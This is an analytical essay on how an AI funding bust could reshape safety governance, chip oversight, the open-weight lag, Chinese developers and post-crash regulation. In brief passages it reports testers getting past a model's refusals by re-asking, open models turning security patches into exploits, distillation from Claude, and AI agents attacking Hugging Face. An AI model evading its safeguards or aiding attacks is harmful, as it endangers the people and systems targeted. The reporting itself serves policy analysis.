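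The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every OpenAI director, and its safety committee can veto decisions on safety. An ordinary takeover would need the Foundation's consent. But nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it would have a strong reason to accept a rescue. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), the law professor Jesse Fried also says that OpenAI might ask state attorneys general to change the terms they agreed in 2025 if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. A bust would make a reasonable valuation harder to get.

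OpenAI's nonprofit directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but backed down after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Staff would find it harder to make that threat during a bust, because few companies would be hiring. But a company rich enough to rescue OpenAI could also afford to hire its staff, so the directors would be in a weak position when bargaining with it.

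*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares both developers to Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the company's agreement with its Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and pressure from investors followed, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion within months, though other things may have contributed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried and Reiter conclude that such guardians can hurt investors and still achieve the opposite of what they want.

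DeepMind is a closer match. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. DeepMind has still kept a substantial safety research group for more than a decade under Google, so a lab can lose special governance without losing its safety work. Both companies also had more bargaining power than an insolvent developer, which could hardly insist on an ethics board.

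### Would a buyer be less careful?

Published comparisons of developers' safety practices give a rough idea. The Future of Life Institute's experts grade companies on their policies, their testing, the harms their products cause and their plans for controlling much stronger AI, among other things. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores only the safety policies that companies publish.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
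|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |
| Z.ai (China) | D | No score |
| DeepSeek (China) | D | No score |
| Alibaba (China) | D− | No score |

These grades give little reason to expect less caution if Google bought OpenAI. A purchase by Meta would be more worrying, although the gap between Meta's and OpenAI's grades narrowed in the institute's 2026 edition. The index doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, which are among the most likely buyers.

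The two comparisons disagree about Google and Meta, which suggests that the differences between middling companies mean little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a longer study of the same kind, helps show why. It gives each criterion a percentage score and a weight, then adds up the results. Anthropic scored 50% for a "strong tone from the top", but that criterion is a third of the mark for culture, which is a tenth of the mark for governance, so a perfect score would have raised the governance mark by less than two points.

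The 50% was based on text in Anthropic's own policy, including the pledge about adequate safeguards that Anthropic dropped two months after the study appeared. Anthropic's 75% for having an oversight body outside the board was also based on what the policy says the Trust will receive. Nobody checked whether the trustees read the reports or ever changed a decision, so a company could raise its score by writing a better document.

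There is hardly any evidence of how grades change after a purchase. xAI's fell from D to F around the time SpaceX bought it, but Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the person in charge stayed the same.

Incentives may be a better guide. A developer inside Alphabet or Microsoft would have no reason to gamble on an untested model to escape insolvency, because its parent could absorb the loss. The parent could also face a larger fine for breaking the rules. If EU regulators counted the whole group's 2025 revenue, Alphabet's maximum fine would be about $12 billion, roughly eight times OpenAI's. But a parent that had paid for a failing developer would want a return, and it could put the models into products with billions of users much faster than the developer could have alone.

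How careful a buyer would be therefore depends on who it is. A sale to a rich hyperscaler would probably remove a developer's most dangerous incentives along with its strongest formal safeguards. A sale to a smaller company that planned to earn back the price quickly would remove the safeguards but leave the incentives. California's law is also less strict with smaller companies, since only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework.

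### Why governments can control chips at all

Takeovers would matter less if governments could watch the chips themselves. Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the case for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compared compute with the other ingredients of AI, such as data, algorithms and skilled people, and found four properties that make it easier to control:

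- **It is detectable.** Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place or a few linked places, with visible buildings and enormous electricity bills.
- **It is excludable.** A government can stop somebody from getting a chip, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public.
- **It is countable.** Chips have known speeds, so a regulator can write a rule in numbers.
- **Few companies supply it.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures most of them, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI.

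Sastry and colleagues proposed using these properties to see who is training what, steer compute towards safer uses, and enforce rules by cutting off violators. They also warned that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

Governments have used some of these ideas. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must then meet extra duties. California's threshold is $10^{26}$. If an H100 achieves 40% of its peak speed, or about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a run of $10^{26}$ operations would take roughly 29,000 H100s about 100 days.

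Governments have had the least success finding out who owns the chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large computing clusters and their locations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European and Californian thresholds apply to developers and don't require anyone to register chips. Regulators trying to learn how a bust had redistributed chips would have to start from estimates like Epoch AI's.

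### How many owners would an inspector have to cover?

Suppose an inspector wants to cover the owners of 90% of the world's AI chips. The five hyperscalers own 71%, and nobody has published enough detail on how the other 29% is divided. If, for illustration, ten medium-sized owners held 1.5% each and 70 small owners held 0.2% each, the inspector would need to cover the five hyperscalers, all ten medium-sized owners and 20 of the small ones, or 35 owners in total.

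| What happens | Owners needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 35 |
| Microsoft buys Oracle | 34 |
| Hyperscalers buy all ten medium-sized owners | 25 |
| Hyperscalers buy five, and the other five sell their chips to buyers with 0.2% each | 63 |
| All ten sell their chips to buyers with 0.2% each | 100 |
| All ten sell their chips to buyers with 0.05% each | 175 |

A merger of two giants would barely change an inspector's list of chip owners to visit, because both were already on it. A takeover of OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't change the list at all, since they own so few chips. Neocloud bankruptcies could shorten the list by more than a quarter or make it five times as long, depending on where the chips go.

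Small owners also can't be ignored. At the end of 2025, 0.2% of the world's AI compute was about 40,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform $10^{26}$ operations in under two and a half months if the owner could link all the chips. The uninspected tenth would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, as much as 50 such owners would have.

A fire sale would also let more customers afford large training runs. At $3 an hour per chip, a run of $10^{26}$ operations costs about $210 million in rent. If idle chips pushed the price down to $1, the run would cost about $70 million. Such a run would still count under the law, but the developer might be unknown to regulators.

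The inspector would have two further problems. First, a chip's owner isn't always its user, so an inspector visiting Oracle might see busy chips without learning that OpenAI was using them, or for what. Epoch AI notes that the chain can be longer, because Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers. An inspector would therefore need the rental contracts as well as the serial numbers. Second, if Chinese companies, including those with smuggled chips, held more than a tenth of the world's compute, no inspector could reach 90% of it without China's cooperation.

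Governments could avoid much of the counting by starting with the chipmakers. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's AI compute, so five companies could record the first buyer of nearly every new chip. A bust wouldn't add many more chipmakers. But a fire sale would make those records out of date unless the law required sellers to report each resale, and that rule would be much easier to introduce before the bankruptcies than during them.

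### Would fewer owners be easier to control?

If hyperscalers absorbed the failed AI developers, governments would have only a handful of companies to deal with. Each owner would have teams of lawyers and a lot to lose from breaking the rules. An agreement to slow down would also be easier to reach and check, because each company could watch a few large rivals instead of dozens of small ones.

The same companies would be harder for governments to overrule. Even Anthropic, which has far fewer products and customers than Google, is promoting its own bill to override state AI laws. A company that owned a third of the world's AI compute, ran government services on it and had just rescued a national champion would have more influence than Anthropic. It could also credibly threaten to end the rescue if it faced strict rules.

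Rivals also help expose each other's flaws. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the weaknesses they found. Staff who object to their company's decisions can speak more freely if another developer might hire them. A wave of takeovers would leave fewer developers to run such tests or hire dissenters.

Some of this independence is already limited. Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic, supplies many of its chips and competes with it through Gemini. Google would hurt its own investment if it published damaging test results about Claude, and any criticism Anthropic made of Google would be aimed at a supplier it can't easily replace. A funding squeeze would strengthen these ties even without a formal takeover.

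Which effect is larger depends on whether governments have inspectors and a legal right to enter data centres. If they do, five large owners would be better than a hundred small ones. Otherwise, concentration would mainly make it easier for a few companies to keep secrets.

### How long would the leaders keep their advantage?

Rules that target a few companies work only while those companies are well ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, model how long that might last. They compare a leader, whose spending on training grows every year, with a "meek" developer whose budget never changes. Better chips and algorithms help both equally. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and the gap in loss after $t$ years is

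$$A(G^tC_0)^{-\alpha} - A\big((G\,g_i)^tC_0\big)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C_0$ is the compute both start with, $G$ is the yearly gain both get from chips and algorithms (about 3.9-fold), and $g_i$ is the yearly growth of the leader's spending (about 3.6-fold). $A$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ (about 0.155) sets how quickly extra compute stops helping.

At first the leader pulls away. But each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement, and the meek developer eventually gets most of the improvements too. On these numbers the gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, counting from when the meek developer's budget could pay for a frontier model. For a budget of $1,000 that was 2017, so the gap with hobbyists should already be closing. For a company that can spend $500 million, roughly the cost of a frontier run in early 2026, the gap would peak around 2029.

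Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a possible "governance window", when regulators can concentrate on a few developers and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They suggest that faster investment by a safe organisation could help safety by lengthening its lead, but warn that the window also lets a small group accumulate power.

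In this model, slower growth in training spending reduces the leader's advantage. If spending doubled each year from the start, instead of growing 3.6-fold, the peak gap would be 37% smaller and would come about six months later. If spending never grew, there would be no gap, and anyone who could afford a frontier run today would keep up with the leader.

A bust makes less difference if it comes after the gap has peaked. When Gundlach and colleagues tried slowing or stopping investment growth after five years, they found little effect on the gap. Their formula also gives the length of the window, if we count it as open while the gap is at least half its boom-time peak, which is an arbitrary cut-off.

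| After year five | Window closes after |
|---|---|
| The boom continues | 9.2 years |
| The leader's spending stops growing | 7.9 years |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold | 9.5 years |

In the second row, a bust shortens the window by about 16 months. The third row includes an effect the model leaves out, which is that a bust would also slow the algorithmic progress that lets everyone else catch up. Using the earlier guess for flat spending, this slowdown roughly cancels the shortening. Whether a bust shortens the window depends on whether it hurts research more than it hurts training runs, which the model can't determine.

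The model may also understate how much a small gap in loss matters. Gundlach and colleagues note that the leader stays ahead for longer on tasks with several steps that must all go right, and that small differences can decide a contest between opponents, such as attackers and defenders of a computer network. Newer training methods that teach AI models from their own attempts, rather than human text, might not follow the formula at all.

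Other evidence suggests faster convergence. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models with those costing 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and found that the gap in benchmark scores had closed quickly. Most people only need to run a good model, and the cost of running one falls much faster than the cost of training one. A rule that limited only who could train the largest models would not cover these users, and neither would inspections of only the largest chip owners.

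## Would the frontier move to Chinese, state-backed and open-weight developers?

Rules for the largest American companies would also leave out their nearest rivals, most of which are Chinese and publish their models' weights. Some of these rivals have a profitable parent company or help from the state, so they might keep training while American developers that depend on investors ran short of money. If so, the rivals' share of the world's most advanced AI work would grow. This argument assumes that the rivals are close enough to the frontier to take over and that a bust wouldn't hurt them too.

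### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better on an index that combines many public tests. This method favors open-weight models, because one counts as matching a closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. If it has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the average lag at three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the gap grew slightly during the boom.

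A general index includes many skills that pose little danger. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking instead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could attack simulated computer networks without help. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed.

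The gap between open-weight and closed models may not have stayed narrow. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI did not know whether open-weight models would repeat them. By October, Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model and was six to seven months behind the closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

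The true gap is probably wider than the general index suggests. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares the two kinds of test, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap about seven months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the American leaders at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

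### Chinese developers need investors too

Z.AI and MiniMax, the only listed Chinese companies that mainly develop AI models, began trading in Hong Kong in January. By late October they had lost a combined $150 billion from their peak values, according to Mint's *China AI Model Stocks' $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*. Neither makes a profit. Investors were worried about a price war, and about DeepSeek and Moonshot, which might list next year and compete for the same investors' money. These worries were mostly domestic, but the American sell-off made things worse. By 20 November the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its record and Hong Kong's main share index had fallen further, Hindustan Times reported.

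On 1 December Z.AI's shares closed 87% below their high, based on prices in *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), an article on a German share-news site. The fall exaggerates the loss of confidence a little, because only about 13.5% of the shares were freely tradable in July, according to *Tencent- und Alibaba-Partner Moonshot entfacht KI-Schock* (2026), so a few sellers can move the price a long way.

A low share price hurts a company mainly when it needs to raise money, and Z.AI had recently done so. It sold about $5 billion of shares and convertible bonds in September, before the worst of the selling. It lost about $150 million in the second quarter, and at that rate the money would last eight years. But Z.AI raised it mainly to buy compute and build its next model, and $5 billion would cover only about six weeks of Anthropic's current compute spending. To raise another $5 billion at early-December share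 prices, Z.AI would have to issue new shares worth about a fifth of its market value.

Developers with rich parent companies are less vulnerable to a bust. Alibaba and Tencent make their own models and have also funded Moonshot, while Xiaomi can pay for its models by selling phones. In a funding squeeze, these three companies would resemble Alphabet more than OpenAI. China has more than ten AI developers, and Alex Liu, an analyst at Bank of America, expects fewer to survive. A bust would probably leave Chinese AI in the hands of a few large technology companies, much as it might in the United States.

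### State money and cheap models

Beijing could replace some of the lost investment, but its known funds are small by American standards. China set up a 344 billion yuan chip fund in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan AI fund in 2025. Together they come to about $55 billion, spread over several years, which is less than the four biggest American hyperscalers now spend in a month. State banks, local governments and cheap electricity provide further help that nobody has added up. The authorities have also sped up share listings for AI and chip companies, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026), though this helps only while investors are buying.

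Other governments could buy into American developers. An Abu Dhabi sovereign fund has already invested in OpenAI and a Qatari one in Anthropic, and a bust would let them buy more at lower prices if Washington allowed it. A fund with oil income can wait years for a return, so a developer it owned would have less reason to rush. In exchange, the fund might want data centres on its own territory, where American and European inspectors would have no right to enter.

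Chinese developers' main commercial advantage is price. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. The ranking overstates their popularity, since most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of early 2025.

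Customers who had to save money in a bust would have more reason to switch to cheap Chinese AI. It could even help cause the bust, and Hindustan Times listed cheap Chinese AI among the threats to American AI companies this autumn.

However, developers earn little from a popular model that anyone can download and run without paying them. Z.AI's revenue in the second quarter was about $71 million, which Anthropic earns in under eight hours at its current rate.

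### Chips and copying

Even with steady funding, Chinese developers would be short of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.AI and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If Anthropic's spending stayed at that level and the two Chinese companies doubled theirs every year, they would need more than three years to catch up. American export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy, and Chinese factories can't yet make up the shortfall.

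A bust might give Chinese developers more access to chips. Chinese companies already rent chips through foreign cloud companies, and idle chips would be cheaper to rent. Chipmakers with unsold stock would also lobby harder for permission to sell to China. This is the most plausible way for a bust to speed up Chinese developers, though the US government could prevent much of it by tightening its rules on chip sales and rentals.

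Epoch AI considers three ways in which a developer with a tenth of the compute could keep up:

- **Finding better algorithms first.** Scarcity encourages a developer to take risks on ideas that save compute, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more.
- **Copying the leaders' methods.** Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But leaders copy too, and a follower that learns a new method still needs months to train a model with it.
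- **Training on the leaders' outputs.** This is often called distillation. About 4 billion tokens of text can be enough to transfer many of a strong model's reasoning skills, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. Distillation works best on the skills a developer chooses to copy, which may be one reason Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models on the hardest exploits.

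A follower can catch up with the leader through distillation and copying, but it needs better algorithms or data to get ahead. In a bust, American developers desperate for revenue might sell access to their best models more widely, which would make distillation easier, but they would also build fewer new models for followers to learn from.

### If the leaders slow down

The gap could close because the followers speed up or because the leaders slow down, and the danger is quite different in each case. Suppose open-weight developers are four months behind and half of their progress comes from copying. If 1 is the speed of progress in the boom, the followers' speed is

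$$v_F = \tfrac{1}{2}v_O + \tfrac{1}{2}v_L$$

where $v_O$ is the speed of their own research and $v_L$ is the speed of the leaders. In the earlier worked example, flat spending gave leaders five months of boom progress a year, so $v_L$ would be 5/12.

Another 12 months of boom might give the leaders a dangerous ability, such as running a major cyberattack without human help. While only closed models have that ability, defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses. AISI calls this preparation time.

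| What happens | Closed leaders reach it after | Open-weight followers reach it after | Defenders' preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boom continues | 12 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| Followers speed up by a quarter, leaders don't slow | 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |
| Leaders slow, followers' own research doesn't | 29 months | 26 months | None |
| Leaders slow, followers' own research halves in speed | 29 months | 35 months | 6 months |
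| Everyone slows equally | 29 months | 38 months | 10 months |

In the third case, the followers overtake the leaders and then have nobody to copy, so they advance only through their own research. They still reach the dangerous ability ten months later than in the boom, but defenders get no warning from a closed model. If the followers never needed to copy anyone, they would reach it after 16 months, as in the boom.

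A bust makes open-weight models dangerous sooner only if it speeds up the followers, most likely by making chips cheap. Otherwise it delays the danger. Chinese developers have lost investors too, so the last two cases fit this autumn's evidence better than the third. But if Alphabet barely slowed down, the leaders would be further ahead than the table implies.

Measuring the lag in months would also become misleading. If all developers slowed equally, the followers would be no further behind in ability, but Epoch AI's method would eventually show the lag rising from four months to nearly ten, because the leaders would take longer to make the same progress. The gap in index points, which averaged eight in early 2026, wouldn't have this problem.

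### Once the weights are public

A company that keeps a model's weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. It loses these options permanently when it publishes the weights. Users can then retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, though they may not need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

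Models behind the frontier can still help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos's argument is stronger for hospitals, but Delangue's view better fits a large software company with its own security team.

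Open weights benefit researchers more clearly, because some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to them. But if the developer of an open-weight model went bankrupt, the model would stay in use with nobody responsible for warning users about its flaws.

A bust might also lead to fewer open releases. Publishing weights helps a company win users, but one that needs revenue may prefer to sell access. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases. A Chinese developer that reached the frontier would have far more valuable weights than it does now, so it might keep them closed.

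### What Beijing requires

Chinese developers face binding rules, mostly about content. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have had to register them and assess their security, and the output must reflect "core socialist values". *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (Bit Wise, 2024) describes a disagreement between two scholars over what registration means in practice. One thought companies only had to file papers, while the other thought regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which would make registration a licence. If the second scholar is right, Beijing already has the power to stop a dangerous release, whether or not it uses it for that purpose.

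The newest account of Chinese thinking on catastrophic risk is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the programme behind it, whose contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, but nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI. The report covers loss of control, deception and self-replication as well as crime and misinformation. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down.

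The report contains much the same ideas as Anthropic's and Google's safety policies, but it treats crime, misinformation and failures of critical systems as more pressing. It also doesn't represent the position of any company or government. It is good evidence that people in Beijing take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but weak evidence about what Chinese developers do. Those developers publish less about catastrophic risk than the leading American ones, which is one reason outside experts gave them low grades.

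Beijing is also taking more interest in who gets its technology. In September, Chinese regulators reportedly began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot after Anthropic accused them of routing sensitive data through Claude, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe*. On 16 October, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026), companies must register exports of these technologies until the final controls take effect. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or a paid connection, but running it on servers abroad would count as an export.

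The rules are light for now. The commerce ministry expects to clear open-source releases almost as soon as companies file them and doesn't plan to control technology that is already public, according to World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within a week, according to a state-affiliated account cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The rules are meant to protect strategic technology, with little attention to safety. Still, the register would let Beijing stop a company from publishing weights, and Beijing would have more reason to do so if Chinese models were the best in the world.

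### Would a smaller gap help the United States and China agree?

President Trump gives the American lead as a reason not to cooperate. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, he put the lead at one to two years and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The lags that Epoch AI and AISI measured are mostly about half that or less, though they leave out unreleased models. If a bust visibly shrank the lead, this reason would weaken.

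Other reasons might replace it. In the racing model, rivals take more risks when they are close together. If American companies stalled, their government might also fund the race, from the defence budget if necessary. Xi might be less keen on coordination if Chinese developers were about to overtake. He has called for it while they are behind, and the side that is behind has the most to gain from a limit.

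The cause of the smaller gap also affects the chance of an agreement. If American developers had merely run short of money, Washington could expect them to pull ahead again when investors returned, and it might refuse an agreement that would prevent this. It would have no such expectation if Chinese developers had caught up through their own research. An agreement seems most likely when both governments think they are roughly level and neither expects that to change soon, and a short funding squeeze wouldn't create those conditions.

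The current US-China talks on AI don't depend much on which country is ahead. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He didn't say whether the channel was working yet (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)). In Shenzhen nine days later, Xi asked for coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

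A warning about a runaway agent is useful to both countries, whatever the gap between them. A limit on training would be harder to agree on and would have to deal with open weights, because anyone can use a published model, including governments that never signed. China could use its new export register to enforce its side of an agreement on open weights. The United States has no equivalent for its open-weight developers, and the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing hacking risks reportedly excludes open models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

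## Would governments regulate AI more or less after a crash?

National and state legislatures will write most of the binding rules for AI developers, whatever Trump and Xi agree to in Miami. After a crash, legislators might impose stricter rules to punish companies that had lost the public's money, or they might decide that a struggling industry needed help and fewer rules.

### Why a crash might open the way to regulation

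A 2025 forum post, *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argues that a crash would be the best time to restrict AI companies, because executives short of money would struggle to resist a coordinated campaign. It also argues that journalists would turn against companies they had admired, and that the public would be angry about the wasted money and the harm AI had already done.

The alternative is to wait for a "warning shot", an AI accident alarming enough to make governments act. The writer thinks this is riskier because nobody knows when such an accident will happen, and a model capable of causing one may already be hard to control. The industry could also win support afterwards for models it called safer.

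Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that AI companies can cut training and research at short notice, while cloud companies are stuck with data centres that take years to pay for themselves, so a slump would hurt the cloud companies most and give AI companies cheap compute. The writer conceded this. Another reader expected richer companies to buy the failed ones, and thought only investors would be outraged. This reader said AI investors expect some bets to fail and care too much about money to start a campaign. The writer replied that artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, some Christians and families targeted by deepfakes were already angry, and that a crash would magnify their anger.

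The point about anger looks right, since the voters who turned against data centres in November 2026 did so before share prices had fallen very far. The objection about richer companies is harder to answer, because a bust that ruined OpenAI would leave Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon with large profits and all their lobbyists.

### Why governments might protect the industry

A government that disliked AI companies might still rescue them to protect pensions and jobs. AI-focused companies account for 45% of the S&P 500's value, according to Persuasion. NHPR reports that AI investment helped the American economy grow at an annual rate of 3.4% in the most recent quarter.

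In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer borrow a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block. In an overt bailout, a government gives a company cash or guarantees its debts. In a covert one, it helps the company through looser rules, lower taxes or protection from competitors.

Rescuing AI developers by loosening rules is probably worse for AI safety than lending them money. A government that lends money can attach conditions. When the United States rescued General Motors in 2009, it made the chief executive resign, and it could similarly require a rescued AI developer to admit inspectors. Loosening rules removes requirements instead, and it attracts less attention because it costs the treasury nothing. After the telecoms crash, for instance, American regulators freed local phone companies from most duties to share new fibre lines with rivals,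 partly to encourage them to invest again.

Supporters of a rescue would have the strongest case in a funding squeeze, because they could say that the technology works and only needs time. If demand failed instead, a government would have less reason to save the developers, though it might still have to save their lenders.

### What earlier crashes produced

Congress did pass major laws after the three most famous American crashes of the past century.

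| Law | Time it took | What it did | How it was later weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 | 43 and 55 months after the crash of October 1929 | Made companies disclose their finances when selling shares; created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police markets | Congress made it harder to sue companies in 1934 and 1995, and cut disclosure for newer companies in 2012 |
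| Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | 28 months after the Nasdaq's peak, eight after Enron's bankruptcy | Made executives certify accounts; set up a board to oversee auditors | Congress exempted small companies in 2010, and newer ones in 2012, from an outside audit of their financial controls |
| Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed | Introduced yearly stress tests for big banks, rules for derivatives and a consumer protection agency | Congress cut back a derivatives rule in 2014, and in 2018 raised the size at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion |

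The core of each law has survived, but the exemptions mattered. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was below the new threshold with about $209 billion of assets. Experience in 2012 also suggests that governments relax rules to revive growth. That year, less than two years after signing Dodd-Frank, Barack Obama signed a law that let young companies raise money with less disclosure.

Congress passed rescues sooner than reforms. In January 1932 it created an agency to lend to banks and railways, 16 months before it passed the first Securities Act. In 2008 Congress approved $700 billion for the financial system 18 days after Lehman failed. Anyone who wanted to attach safety conditions to an AI rescue would therefore have to draft them before the crash.

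Two of the three reforms also had to wait for a new president. Franklin Roosevelt signed the Securities Act 12 weeks after taking office, and Obama signed Dodd-Frank after 18 months. If Trump blocked new AI laws until he left office in January 2029, and his successor took between 12 weeks and 18 months to sign one, the law would arrive between April 2029 and July 2030. That is two and a half to nearly four years after the Nasdaq's October 2026 peak. A two-year funding squeeze would be over by then, and developers might already be catching up.

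Sarbanes-Oxley shows that Congress can move faster. The House passed a weaker bill in April 2002, while the Senate was still working on its own. In June the telecoms company WorldCom admitted hiding $3.8 billion of expenses. Five weeks later President Bush signed the final law, which had passed 423–3 in the House and 99–0 in the Senate. Share prices had been falling for more than two years by then, so the scandal probably did more than the losses to get the law passed.

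### Would anger over losses produce rules on dangerous AI?

These laws protected investors, borrowers and the financial system. A close equivalent for AI would force companies to reveal more about their debts and about suppliers who invest in their own customers. Persuasion proposes similar measures, including stronger barriers between banks and private lenders, and stress tests that assume data-centre debt has gone bad. These measures might prevent a financial crisis, but a developer could comply with all of them and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

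Financial laws can still help AI safety indirectly. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about agreements they said illegally discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators. The rule they relied on came from Dodd-Frank, which Congress passed with banks in mind. Legislators could also borrow from Sarbanes-Oxley, under which executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. A similar rule for safety tests would give chief executives a strong reason to check the results.

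A bill about financial concerns can also become a safety law after an accident. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the high price of medicines, but his bill stalled. In the summer of 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused severe birth defects. The law Congress passed that October dropped Kefauver's main measures on prices, but it required companies to prove that new drugs worked and gave the government more power over their safety. Anger over AI losses might likewise lead to a bill, and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face might then determine what it contains.

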